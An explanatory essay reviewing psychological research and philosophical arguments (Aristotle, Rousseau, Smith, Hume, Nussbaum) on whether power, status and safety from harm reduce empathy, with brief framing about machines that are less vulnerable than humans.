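# Power, status and the decline of empathy in advantaged people, and what it implies for machines less vulnerable than humans

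## What power, status, class and empathy mean, and how they are measured

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people who have power, or merely feel that they have it, notice less of what others see, feel and suffer. They have put students in charge of one another for an hour, surveyed managers and their staff, and compared rich people with poor ones. Some of the best-known results did not reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments with far more participants. Other results have never been tested this way, and attempts to pool the findings have had mixed results. The question has recently become relevant to machines too, as a few researchers propose to build machines that would care about people because the machines themselves could come to harm. It is unclear whether such machines would still care once they had become stronger and safer than the people around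 them.

### Power, status and social class

Most psychologists in this field use the definition that *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) set out for management scholars, in which power is "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". The resource may be money, a grade, a job or praise, or something unpleasant, such as a tedious task that one person can hand to another. It has to matter to somebody. A manager who picks staff for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to be on it. The control also has to be unequal. If an employee can get the same thing elsewhere, the manager has less power over her, and if she is the only one who understands the billing software, the manager also depends on her, despite ranking higher. The definition does not require influence, because a person can hold power without using it.

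The sense of power is a person's own estimate of how far they can control or influence others. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, as either a passing state or a lasting trait. *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?* (Tost, 2015) gives reasons to doubt that having actual control reliably makes people feel powerful, including research on people who hold authority but feel powerless.

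Magee and Galinsky define status as the respect or admiration that others grant. A person cannot seize it the way they could seize a budget. Social class is a person's position by income, education and occupation. Subjective social class is the rung on which people place themselves when a researcher shows them a ladder that stands for their society.

Each of these can occur without the others. *Ups and Downs* (Leach, 2018) uses tax collectors as an example of power without status. A tax inspector disliked by the whole town can still fine any shopkeeper in it. A village elder whose judgement everyone admires, but who controls no land, money or appointments, has status without power. An heiress with two degrees who has just moved to a city where nobody knows her belongs to a high social class but has no power or status there. A junior clerk who is convinced that the office does as he says,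 while his colleagues quietly ignore him, has a sense of power but no actual power.

In practice, the categories overlap. Tost imagines two teammates, Pat and Sandy. Pat has the team's esteem and gives Sandy an order that Sandy does not want to follow. That esteem gives Pat power over Sandy only if Sandy wants Pat's or the team's approval, because Pat then controls something Sandy values.

### Four things called empathy

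"Empathy" is a more ambiguous word than "power". Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, counts more than half a dozen phenomena that go by the name and argues that they are separate psychological states, not parts of one thing. Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, treat empathy as one construct with several dimensions, while Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, reserve the word for shared feeling. A claim that powerful people "lack empathy" therefore means little until we know which state the researcher measured, and four of these states are relevant here.

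Perspective-taking is working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or feels, such as realising that a 6 on the table looks like a 9 to the person sitting opposite. Empathic accuracy is how correctly one judges another person's thoughts or emotions. A doctor may carefully imagine how a patient reacts to a cancer diagnosis, but *Empathy is not so perfect!* points out that this improves the doctor's understanding only if what the doctor imagines is accurate. Sharing another person's feeling means feeling something similar while knowing that it started with them. Empathic concern, or compassion, is caring about another person's welfare and wanting their suffering to end. *Heartfelt empathy?* notes that it need not involve any shared feeling.

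Perspective-taking, accuracy, shared feeling and concern can each occur without the other three. Suppose four people pass a man sitting in a hospital corridor, frightened about a test result. An administrator tries to reason out how he must feel, wrongly decides that he is bored, and walks on, feeling nothing and taking no interest. This is perspective-taking alone. A card player who is practised at reading faces sees at once that the man is afraid, but hasn't tried to imagine his situation, feels nothing and doesn't care. This is accuracy alone. A visitor catches the man's dread and feels her own stomach tighten, but she mistakes his mood for anger, gives no thought to its cause, and only wants to get away. She shares his feeling without understanding it or being concerned for him. A porter feels calm and thinks the man is merely tired, but brings him tea because he wants him to be comfortable.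 The porter is concerned for the man without sharing his fear or recognising it.

Clinical cases show that understanding what others feel is distinct from sharing it. According to Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, people with psychopathy can often tell what others feel but do not share it to the usual degree, whereas autistic people tend to have difficulty reasoning about other minds but often show ordinary distress and concern when someone suffers. Stietz and colleagues add that people take others' perspectives to manipulate them as well as to help them. They also distinguish the capacity for empathy from the propensity to use it. In the evidence they review, psychopathic people can share another's pain when they deliberately try, but do not do so spontaneously. Any finding about power raises the same question, because a manager who overlooks a subordinate's misery may be unable to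 see it or may not be looking.

Another recurring measure is motor resonance, which is activity in an observer's motor system while they watch someone else act, as if the brain were faintly rehearsing the movement. Researchers can measure it with electrodes on the scalp. It concerns movement and is a poor measure of compassion. Zaki and Ochsner report that autistic people show less of it, though their concern for people in pain is often typical.

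Researchers measure the rest with questionnaires and with tasks such as naming the emotion in a photographed face. The most common questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has separate scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern, absorption in fictional characters, and personal distress, the self-centred upset that the visitor in the corridor felt. Such scores are only loosely related to the empathy people report in daily life. When Depow and Inzlicht prompted 246 American adults seven times a day for a week, trait questionnaires and a related task together explained between 3 and 15 percent of the variation in the empathy people reported from moment to moment.

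### Three ways of studying power

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) used two of the main methods in *From Power to Action*. They studied willingness to act, but later researchers used the same procedures to study empathy.

In the power recall task, participants write about a time when they had power or lacked it. In the 2003 experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, some participants described "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals". The instructions defined power as controlling whether someone got what they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. Other participants described a time when someone had such power over them, and many studies add a neutral group that writes about an ordinary day. Participants are assigned to groups at random, so if the groups then behave differently, the difference is due to the writing or to luck. It is harder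 to tell which part of the writing matters. In the 2003 experiment, the essays about having power also described more action than the essays about lacking it. Galinsky and colleagues checked whether this explained their result and concluded that it did not, but remembering power also brings to mind other things that could affect behaviour. The task gives participants no actual control over anyone, so if it works, it works by changing their sense of power. Lammers et al., among others, have since examined when it changes behaviour at all.

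Assigned roles come closer to the definition. In another of the 2003 experiments, people arrived in twos and threes and filled in a leadership questionnaire. The experimenters pretended to choose a manager from the answers, but had drawn the roles at random beforehand. The manager was to direct the others in building a Lego model, grade them in private, and decide how to divide a $15 bonus. This gives one person control over something that others want, and because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour suggests that the role caused it. But the roles differ in more than power. Managers have more to plan than subordinates do, they know how a manager is supposed to behave, and they had just heard that their answers made them the best person for the job. The power was also brief and never exercised, since the experimenter ended the session before anyone built anything.

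With both methods, a difference between people with power and people without it could reflect a change in either group. Galinsky and colleagues therefore tested 17 extra participants who had no role. Experiments without such a group cannot separate the effects of power from those of powerlessness.

Researchers can also study how people's existing rank, income or questionnaire answers relate to other things about them. Leach notes that income and job role often serve as proxies for control over resources. Wasiel, Górski and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Connection Between Position-Based Power and Social Status across Seventy Cultures*, surveyed 18,096 people about how much control various powerholders have and how much respect they receive. Such studies can examine advantages that a laboratory cannot give people, such as a fortune or twenty years of seniority. But if a survey finds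 that senior managers score lower on concern than their juniors, it cannot alone show why. Seniority may have dulled their concern, people with little concern may have climbed faster, or long hours may have earned them promotion and left them too tired to care.

### Reading the numbers

The 2003 experiments also supply figures for the statistical terms that any account of this research needs.

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Coders rated the amount of action in the high-power essays at 4.27 on a seven-point scale and in the low-power essays at 3.45. The standard deviation was about 1.29, so d is 0.82 divided by 1.29, or roughly 0.63. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

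Researchers often report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio. After writing, the participants sat in front of an annoying fan, and 18 of the 26 in the high-power group did something about it, compared with 14 of the 33 in the low-power group. The odds of acting were therefore 18 to 8 (2.25) and 14 to 19 (0.74), which gives an odds ratio of about 3.05, where 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the probabilities, and here the high-power group was only 1.6 times as likely to act.

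A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 studies. For the fan it runs from about 1.03 to 9.0, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants, usually many more of them. With four times as many people and the same proportions, the interval for the fan would narrow to between 1.8 and 5.2.

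Preregistration means recording hypotheses and rules of analysis before analysing the data. Depow and Inzlicht preregistered a rule to drop anyone who answered fewer than seven surveys, which removed 39 of 285 people. If they could have chosen the cut-off afterwards, they could have tried five, seven and ten and kept whichever suited the hypothesis.

Publication bias occurs when positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Suppose power had no effect, and 100 laboratories looked for one using a test that gives a false positive one time in twenty. About five would appear to find an effect. If only those five published, readers would see five positive results and no negative ones.

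### Power over others and safety from harm

Nobody designed these methods to vary how easily a person can be harmed. Leach distinguishes power over other people from power to get what one wants for oneself, and even those two are hard to separate in an experiment. Galinsky and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the managers in their experiment would control their own share of the bonus as well as everyone else's, so the design could not show which kind of control produced the effect.

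Vulnerability is a person's liability to suffer harm, to lose what they need, or to depend on others for it, and it can vary separately from power. A king who needs a taster at every meal has great power but is in constant danger, while a hermit with a clean spring and a full cellar has power over nobody and little to fear. The two ideas overlap in that having power over someone means, by definition, depending less on that person than they depend on you, but this applies only to one partner and one resource. The manager in the Lego experiment controls $15 but is as exposed to illness, injury and bereavement as the subordinates. A machine might be like the hermit, with no authority over anyone and very little that could hurt it. Most experiments on power vary control over a partner, but the question about machines is how concern for others changes when vulnerability itself diminishes.

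## Aristotle to Rousseau: the claim that people who feel safe do not pity

The argument that safety reduces concern for others goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a handbook on persuasion from the fourth century BC. To help speakers stir pity, Aristotle describes two kinds of people who do not feel it. The completely ruined suppose that the worst has already happened to them. The "immensely fortunate" think they have every good thing in life, including safety from harm, so they conclude that they cannot be harmed and feel something closer to insolence than pity.

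Both cases follow from Aristotle's definition of pity as pain at the sight of serious harm that strikes someone who does not deserve it, and that we might expect to strike us or a friend before long. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), prefers to translate his Greek word, *eleos*, as "compassion". *Eleos* is close to what psychologists call empathic concern, although Aristotle defines it as a pain and does not include a wish to help.

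For Aristotle, pity does not simply rise with danger, because panic-stricken people are too absorbed in their own troubles to feel any. He repeats a story about Amasis, a king of Egypt, who did not weep when he saw his son led off to die but did weep when he saw a friend begging. His son's death was so close to him that it was terrible rather than pitiful, and terror drives out pity. The people most inclined to pity are between panic and complacency: those who have suffered and escaped, the old, the educated (who take long views), and anyone with parents, a wife or children to worry about. Remembering a similar misfortune can also make people feel pity, even if they do not expect another. A man could therefore be safe and still pity the poor because he was once poor, or because his daughter might become poor.

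### Rousseau's kings

Rousseau, in *Emile ou de l'éducation* (1762), used the same idea to explain the cruelty of the upper classes. The book follows the upbringing of an imaginary boy, and in Book IV, when Emile is about sixteen, his tutor sets out to teach him pity. Rousseau sums up the lesson in three maxims. The first is that we put ourselves in the place of people who are worse off than we are, never of those who are happier. The second is that we pity others only for ills we think could happen to us too. The third is that how much we pity people depends on how much feeling we attribute to them, not on the size of their misfortune.

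Rousseau's argument depends mostly on his maxim about exemption. He writes that kings have no pity for their subjects because they count on never being mere human beings, and that the rich are hard on the poor because they have no fear of becoming poor. He thought the Turks kinder than his own countrymen because under an arbitrary government anyone could lose his rank and fortune overnight. In a note, he added that this seemed to be changing, with ranks becoming more fixed and people becoming harder. That would be a case of pity declining as security grew, but his only support for it is the recurring theme in Eastern romances that fortunes can turn. Nussbaum calls it a "dubious observation".

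The tutor's remedy is to frighten the boy. Emile must learn not to rely on birth, health or riches, because he may be dying within the hour or rowing in the galleys of Algiers within the year. He has to see and feel these calamities, not just hear about them. Rousseau expects the objection that this will make Emile a coward, and replies that the first task is to make him human.

Rousseau also explains the hardness of the rich by his maxim that our pity for others depends on how much feeling we attribute to them. We barely pity a cart-horse in its stable, he says, because we assume that it isn't thinking about the blows it has had or the work to come. Rich people who harm the poor ease their consciences in much the same way, by telling themselves that their victims are too stupid to feel it. A rich man could misjudge other people's feelings like this however vulnerable he was to misfortune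 himself.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the claims of Aristotle and Rousseau make a short argument:

1. People pity a misfortune only if they think it could also happen to them or to someone close to them.
2. People with great power, wealth or rank think that many common misfortunes could not happen to them or to anyone close to them.
3. Therefore such people do not pity those who suffer these misfortunes.
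4. Therefore a person who gains power, wealth or rank, and comes to think this way, will stop pitying them.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Rousseau's rhetoric suggests. A millionaire who no longer worries about rent may still worry about cancer, in which case the argument predicts that she will pity a cancer patient but not an evicted tenant. It predicts that a ruler will feel no pity at all only if he thinks himself safe from everything, like the man Aristotle describes, and there are probably few such people.

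Whether powerful people feel exempt from misfortune is a factual question, and Aristotle and Rousseau offer only examples. Power can also make people feel less safe, as it might a king who has his food tasted for poison.

Finding that the rich treat the poor harshly would not confirm the argument either. Aristotle's definition of pity also requires that the sufferer not deserve the misfortune, and a rich man may think that poor people brought poverty on themselves. Nussbaum cites the sociologist Candace Clark, who found that Americans are generally less willing than Europeans to see poverty as bad luck, because many of them believe that hard work determines economic success. Someone who believes this could fear going bankrupt and still feel no pity for a bankrupt neighbour.

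### Actual, believed or imagined exposure

It is also unclear what kind of vulnerability pity is supposed to require. Suppose a banker's firm will collapse tomorrow, and she has no idea. If pity requires actual vulnerability, she already meets the condition for pitying people who have lost their jobs. If it requires believing she is vulnerable, she won't meet it until she hears the news. If she only has to be able to imagine losing her job, she could have pitied them all along.

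Rousseau's writing supports each of these readings. He says that human weakness makes us sociable and that he cannot conceive how a being that needed nothing could love anything, which sounds like a claim about actual vulnerability. His maxim about exemption, however, uses the verb *croire*, to believe. He also says that nobody becomes compassionate until imagination begins to carry him outside himself.

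The argument works best if pity depends on believing that one is vulnerable. Every king can fall ill, and Rousseau insists that all human beings are "condemned to die", so if actual vulnerability were enough for pity, no king would be pitiless. Even if it is necessary, it cannot explain why some people pity and others don't, because everyone is vulnerable. Aristotle likewise writes of what people suppose, think and expect. Actual vulnerability could still matter indirectly, since people who have been hurt know what it is like and have reason to expect it again. A machine's estimate of its own safety could also differ from its actual safety, because an engineer could make the machine safer without changing the estimate.

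Rousseau's remark about a being without needs also involves a separate idea, dependence on others. Smith, in *Of Those Systems Which Deduce the Principle of Approbation from Self-Love*, attributes to Thomas Hobbes the view that people take refuge in society because they cannot live in ease or safety without help, not because they love their own kind. Rousseau separates need from suffering when he says that common needs unite us by interest and common miseries by affection. A being that no longer needed anyone's help would lose its self-interested reason to unite with others, but would not necessarily lose its affection for them.

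### Smith and Hume on concern without exposure

The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith grounds sympathy in imagination, and one of his examples challenges any view that bases pity on expecting to suffer the same misfortune. In a passage from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that Nussbaum quotes, a man who has lost his reason laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. Anyone who sees him feels anguish, which they cannot have caught from him because he feels none. Smith says they are considering what they would feel if they were in his condition and could still judge it with their present reason, which he admits is perhaps impossible.

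An Aristotelian could answer that any of the onlookers might go mad one day, so they do share the madman's vulnerability, even if they could never be mad and lucid at once. That answer is harder to give for another of Smith's cases, a mother's pity for a sick infant that cannot understand its own situation, because no adult expects to become an infant again. Aristotle can explain the mother's pity, since the child is hers, but a childless stranger may pity the infant too. To explain the stranger's pity, an Aristotelian would have to count pain or illness in general as the shared misfortune, and by that standard almost everyone is vulnerable to almost every misfortune.

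Smith did not think imagination reliable. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes at length in *Compassion & terror*, he imagines an earthquake swallowing up China and asks how a humane European would take the news. The man would express sorrow, reflect on "the precariousness of human life", and go back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would snore through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen. An earthquake had destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, so a European of Smith's day had good reason to think he could suffer the same fate, yet the man in Smith's example still sleeps. Distance seems to matter more than shared vulnerability, and rich people who live apart from poor ones may be indifferent for the same reason.

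In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Smith's friend David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but only our compassion and kindness would hold us back. We would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. For Hume, justice consists of rules that people keep because the rules are useful to everyone who lives under them, and rules that restrained us towards creatures who could never hurt us would be useless.

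Hume therefore disagrees with Rousseau about the effect of security. He thinks that when the strong have nothing to fear from the weak, justice no longer obliges them but humanity still does. He also retells the poets' fable of a golden age, when rivers ran with wine and milk, there were no storms, and people felt only affection, compassion and sympathy. They didn't need justice, because they lacked nothing. Hume presents the story as a fable, but he sees no contradiction in people being both safe and kind.

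Hume writes that Europeans were tempted to imagine that they stood as far above the "Indians" as humans stand above animals, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In his view, they still had a duty to be gentle but stopped observing it. If compassion is the only restraint left on the strong, how they treat the weak depends on how well it holds, and in Hume's example it failed.

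### Nussbaum's revision

Nussbaum starts from Aristotle's definition but changes the part about being vulnerable to the same suffering. She holds that compassion consists of three judgements: that something seriously bad has happened, that the sufferer did not bring it on themselves (or not all of it), and that the sufferer's good is among the things one cares about for their own sake. She calls the third the eudaimonistic judgement, from the Greek word for flourishing. She describes the thought that one could suffer the same thing as "not necessary, but usually very important" for reaching this third judgement.

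She means less by that phrase than it may suggest. A few pages earlier, she describes the recognition of one's own related vulnerability as "frequently an indispensable" requirement for compassion in human beings. She thinks compassion without shared vulnerability is conceivable but rare in people. Her example is an all-knowing, loving god, who would understand what suffering means to mortals without having faced it and would already care about them. Human beings tend to lack both the knowledge and the love, and thinking "this could be me" helps to supply them.

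Nussbaum points out that the gods of actual religions are less clear examples. Zeus weeps for Sarpedon, but Sarpedon is his son. The Christian god suffers in his own person and in his son's. The bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who has escaped suffering, once endured what others still endure. She adds that caring about someone is itself a form of vulnerability, because their troubles can then hurt you. That is true, but it doesn't support the older argument, because it makes everyone who cares vulnerable by definition. We then can't use the argument to predict whether thicker walls or a larger fortune would make anyone care less.

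Animals are a harder test, and Nussbaum is inconsistent about them. In *Upheavals of Thought* she says we feel compassion for animals based on a shared vulnerability to pain and hunger. In her essay *Compassion & terror*, first given as a lecture in 2002, she says we feel it without relying on any imagined similarity, and she uses this as evidence that the thought of similar possibilities is not strictly necessary for compassion. The example of the god does not depend on this point.

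The Stoics, ancient philosophers who held that only reason and will truly matter, agreed that a person beyond harm would not pity, and they thought this was good. *Compassion* by Nussbaum traces this view to Socrates, who thought that a good person cannot be harmed. If losing your money or health is no real harm, people who pity you for it are mistaken. A Stoic sage would feel no pity however poor or ill he became, because he would deny that the misfortune was serious.

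### What happens to someone who becomes safe

Suppose a cleaner has spent years one missed wage away from eviction, then inherits a fortune and buys her house outright. Aristotle would expect her to keep pitying evicted tenants as long as she remembers her own fear or has a brother who still rents. Her pity might grow if she had been too frightened to think about anyone else. He would expect little pity from someone born rich who has no such memories or relatives.

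Taken literally, Rousseau's maxim about exemption implies that her pity depends on what she believes now. She would stop pitying people who are evicted once she decided that it could never happen to her, though she would still pity the sick. Her pity for the evicted would return if somebody convinced her that she could lose her fortune.

On Adam Smith's account, a woman who no longer risks eviction may pity tenants as much as before, because she can still imagine being evicted. But if she moves to a street where everyone owns their home, she will see less of tenants' troubles and think about them less. Rich people who live among tenants should therefore show more concern for them than equally rich people who do not.

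On Hume's view, gaining power over others threatens fairness more than compassion. If a woman becomes a landlord whose tenants cannot sue her or move elsewhere, only her kindness protects them. She might feel as sorry for them as ever and still keep their deposits. Researchers who measured only how powerful people divide money could therefore mistake a loss of fear for a loss of compassion.

On Nussbaum's account, the woman already cares about her old neighbours, and paying off her house does not change that. But it would be harder for her to begin caring about a stranger whose trouble she no longer expects to share.

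## 1972 to 2013: the first experiments on power holders and the theories that followed

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis published "Does Power Corrupt?", which reported an experiment on a question that Rousseau had answered with remarks about kings. Twenty-eight business students each supervised workers at a distance in a simulated job. Kipnis told half the students that they had formal powers, such as giving raises, docking pay and transferring workers. The other half were told of no such powers and had to rely on persuasion.

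*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that in Kipnis's experiment, the managers with powers tried to influence their workers 198 times, about 14 times each, and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16 percent). The managers without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no other means. The managers' later opinions of their workers are more informative. Kipnis asked them to rate a worker's ability and value to the company, and to say whether they would rehire or promote the worker. Managers with powers gave significantly lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence their workers, the less they valued them. They also tended to attribute the workers' effort to outside causes such as pay, while managers without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation.

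Kipnis also asked the managers whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke. Of those with powers, 35 percent (5 of 14) said yes, compared with 79 percent (11 of 14) of those without. The odds of saying yes were 6.6 times as high for managers without powers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 35. Power probably made managers less keen to meet the worker, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

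A manager who offers a raise and then sees output go up can credit the raise, while one who could only ask has to suppose that the worker chose to try harder. This reasoning might explain the low ratings, and it would not be unreasonable, since the raise may have caused the increase. The link between frequent influence and low ratings could also run the other way, if managers tried most often to influence workers they already thought were poor. Nobody in the simulation was in distress, and Kipnis measured esteem and the wish for company, which are at most related to empathic concern.

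Four decades later, MacLellan looked for a replication and found none, and the specialists he wrote to knew of none. He ran his own as an undergraduate thesis, with seven students as managers. Each sat alone at a computer and supervised two fictitious workers by email while they supposedly solved Sudoku puzzles in the next room. Four of the managers could raise a worker's pay by two dollars, threaten to deduct two dollars, or fire the worker. Of 28 emails, only two contained a threat of punishment, one from a manager with these powers and one from a manager without them. MacLellan contrasts this with the 84 percent of attempts that used formal powers in 1972, and suggests that managers no longer find such methods acceptable.

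The two figures measure different things. MacLellan counted only threats as a use of power. Raises were among the powers in Kipnis's experiment, and all four of MacLellan's managers with powers offered the two-dollar raise. He found no significant differences in how the managers rated their workers, but with four managers in one group and three in the other, only a very large difference could have reached significance. Three of the seven managers also questioned whether the workers were real. The thesis is therefore weak evidence for or against Kipnis's result.

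### Fiske: people watch those they depend on

According to Leach, psychologists' interest in power faded after the early 1970s and revived when Susan Fiske published *Controlling other people* (1993), a paper about stereotyping. Fiske argues that people have limited attention and direct it where it is useful. A secretary whose hours and pay depend on her boss has good reason to learn his moods, because predicting him gives her back some control. The boss can get what he wants without learning hers. He may also have too many other demands on his attention to study her, or a strong need for dominance may make him unwilling to. He then relies on stereotypes, which take less effort and help to justify his position.

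Fiske's theory extends easily to suffering, though she was not writing about it. A boss who pays little attention to his secretary may not notice that she has been crying. If he does, he may explain it with a stereotype about women or young people and look no further. He loses empathic accuracy first, and may still feel concern when he recognizes that someone is upset.

The experiments suggest that power can lead people to seek out information that fits a stereotype, as well as to overlook information that doesn't. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2016) describes a 1996 experiment in which Fiske and Eric Dépret asked people to judge White and Latino applicants for an internship. Some participants believed their judgement would count for 30 percent of the final decision, and others believed it would count for nothing. Those who thought they had a say spent longer reading the details that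 fitted a stereotype. In *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (2000), Fiske and others distinguished two processes. When people don't depend on someone, they stereotype "by default", overlooking whatever doesn't fit, and when they control someone, they stereotype "by design", seeking out whatever does. Someone who neither depends on others nor controls them should therefore stereotype only by default.

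Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, report two experiments that count against Fiske's theory. People who controlled others, and did not depend on them, got to know those others better than the others got to know them. Participants played professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting, with the professors making the decisions. The professors were better at telling the students apart as individuals, and MacLellan adds that they remembered more details of the exchange. This may be because the professors had few students and little else to do, so they were not overloaded. A further experiment gives this explanation some support, because the professors' advantage shrank when Overbeck and Park added a task that made them responsible for the organisation's goals. Even so, the professors paid attention to their students without needing to, so a lack of dependence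 is not enough to make people inattentive.

### Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson: more reward, less threat

In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) explained the effects of power using the psychologist Jeffrey Gray's idea of two motivational systems in the brain. The approach system responds to rewards and moves a person towards them. The inhibition system responds to threats by interrupting what the person is doing and making them watchful. They argued that powerful people have plenty of rewards within reach and few people to stop them, so their approach system is active, and they feel good, judge quickly and act on impulse. Powerless people face more threats and punishments, which activate the inhibition system and make them anxious, careful and attentive to others. One of the paper's examples is that US Supreme Court justices reasoned in more complex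 ways when writing for a minority than when writing for a unanimous court.

Power could weaken the response to suffering at several points in this chain. Someone who feels no threat has less reason to monitor other people's moods, and a colleague's misery offers little to someone focused on rewards. Quick judgement also encourages blame. Keltner and colleagues argue that powerful people hold the powerless responsible for their own circumstances. Aristotle's definition implies that this belief can rule out pity even in people who feel unsafe.

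Of the theories psychologists proposed in these decades, this one comes closest to Rousseau's, because it partly explains power holders' inattention to others by their safety from threat. But Rousseau tied pity to fear of suffering the same misfortune, whereas power holders in this theory are less watchful in general. If Keltner and colleagues are right, any serious threat to a rich man's position, not just the prospect of poverty, should make him more attentive to other people, and they do expect unstable hierarchies to restrain the powerful.

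Guinote cites evidence that people whose power is unstable or illegitimate watch others' emotions more closely, but also that teachers and other carers who feel powerless punish more. Making powerful people feel threatened might therefore help them read others' emotions more accurately without making them care more about those people.

Some of the intermediate steps are also in doubt. In five studies with 1,046 people, Leach found that high power improved people's mood in neutral and pleasant situations but made no reliable difference in unpleasant ones, which would include a conversation with a distressed employee. He also points out that bold behaviour could come from a stronger approach system alone, so it does not show that power weakens inhibition. Guinote accepts that power activates approach but doubts that it makes people seek pleasure. She cites a study of monkeys that had similar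 dopamine levels while they lived alone. Once they were housed together and formed a hierarchy, the dominant monkeys had more dopamine, but the subordinates took more cocaine when they had the chance. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues have since pooled tests of the whole theory in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2025).

Power would be reducing concern by some route other than the one Keltner and colleagues describe if people given secure, unaccountable power responded less to suffering but remained as watchful as before, in the same mood and no more interested in rewards.

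### Guinote: it depends on the goal

Guinote's own theory, the situated focus theory of 2007, is meant to explain why powerful people behave so differently from one situation to the next. People without power have to keep track of many things, because almost anything might turn out to matter. People with power can concentrate on whatever serves their current goal, ignore the rest and act promptly. Whether they respond to suffering therefore depends on whether it is relevant to that goal.

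In one of her experiments, participants described either a working day or a day off and then read information about work and social life. Those with power paid more attention to the work information if they had described a working day and to the social information if they had described a day off, and their attention shifted more than that of people without power. The goal can also be a bodily need. Hungry participants with power ate more in a tasting task than hungry participants without it. This narrow focus can also lead to poor predictions. Students who believed they were making decisions about rules for other students were more likely to underestimate how long their coursework would take, because they thought about the coursework and forgot what might delay it.

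On this theory, neither safety nor independence reduces concern for others by itself. If powerful people often neglect others, it is because of the goals they usually have. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries about their goals, growth of the business consistently came first and its continuity second, and neither goal usually has much to do with an employee's grief.

Guinote's theory is easy to defend against contrary results, because its defenders can always say that an inattentive manager had some other goal. A fair test has to set the goal beforehand. Researchers could ask people with and without power to look after the same unhappy person. If those with power noticed less of the unhappiness, the result would count against the theory.

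### Magee and Smith: unequal dependence, unequal distance

*The social distance theory of power* (Magee and Smith, 2013) starts from the unequal dependence that power involves. If an employee needs her manager more than he needs her, he will feel more distant from her than she feels from him. Because he feels distant, he spends less effort working out what she thinks and feels, and responds to it less. Distance also makes his thinking more abstract, so when she is off work with a bad back, he is more likely than her workmates to think of her as part of a six percent absence rate.

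Kipnis's question about coffee is close to a direct measure of this distance. Managers who could change a worker's pay needed the worker's goodwill less than managers who could only ask, and fewer of them wanted to meet for coffee. Their answers are hard to explain with a simple version of the approach theory, since an active approach system should, if anything, make people more sociable. But Fiske could explain them by the managers' lack of dependence on the worker, and Guinote could say that a worker's company was irrelevant to managers whose goal was output.

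More recently, Foulk and colleagues compared employees' ordinary working days with "power days", on which the researchers had made them feel powerful. On power days, the employees reported behaving more abusively towards their co-workers. The researchers think social distance is the likely reason. But the employees reported that others were ruder to them on those days, so some of the abuse may have been retaliation.

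Magee and Smith's theory requires powerful people to feel more distant from people without power than people without power feel from the powerful. But *It's Lonely at the Bottom (Too)* (2019) develops the idea that powerlessness also makes employees feel less close to others. Leach mentions that the theory also fits poorly with powerful people becoming keener to connect with others after being left out.

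Dependence on others is one part of vulnerability, so both this theory and Fiske's give a reason to expect less concern from people who come to need others less, even if they can still fall ill or be bereaved. Neither theory implies that physical safety would have the same effect on someone who still needed other people's help.

### One manager, two goals

Suppose Ruth manages thirty people on a warehouse packing floor. One of them, Daniel, lost his father last week and has told nobody. His hands shake, and he packs 40 boxes an hour instead of his usual 60. In one version, Ruth's goal is to get the orders out. In the other, the company has made staff welfare her main responsibility and will judge her on it. None of the theorists discusses this case, but we can use each theory to predict what Ruth would probably do.

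| Theory | Ruth's goal is output | Ruth's goal is staff welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Fiske | She can cover Daniel's work with overtime and has 29 other people to manage, so she takes him for a slacker and moves on. | Her own success now depends on how Daniel is doing, so she looks more closely, if thirty people are not too many to watch. |
| Keltner and colleagues | Confident and eager to meet her target, she snaps at him for being slow. | Helping him now counts as a success, so she acts at once, perhaps sending him home without asking whether he wants to be alone. |
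| Guinote | She quickly notices that he has slowed down but pays no attention to his hands. | She notices his hands before his workmates do. |
| Magee and Smith | She sees a shortfall in packing capacity. | She writes a generous policy on bereavement leave and fails to see that Daniel needs it. |

Guinote describes a similar, later study by Overbeck and Park (2006), in which power holders in simulated organisations that put people first paid more attention to their subordinates than those in organisations that put the product first. The result supports Guinote's emphasis on goals but does not rule out the other theories. Fiske, for example, could say that managers depend more on their staff in an organisation that puts people first.

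Comparing Ruth with a workmate who has no authority but also wants to look after Daniel would distinguish the theories better. Guinote's theory implies that Ruth will notice more than the workmate, and Magee and Smith's implies that she will notice less. On Fiske's theory, the two should notice about the same amount if they are equally busy and have equally good reasons to watch Daniel. If Keltner and colleagues are right, Ruth will step in sooner but with a poorer idea of what is wrong, although knowing that the company will check on her should make her more careful.

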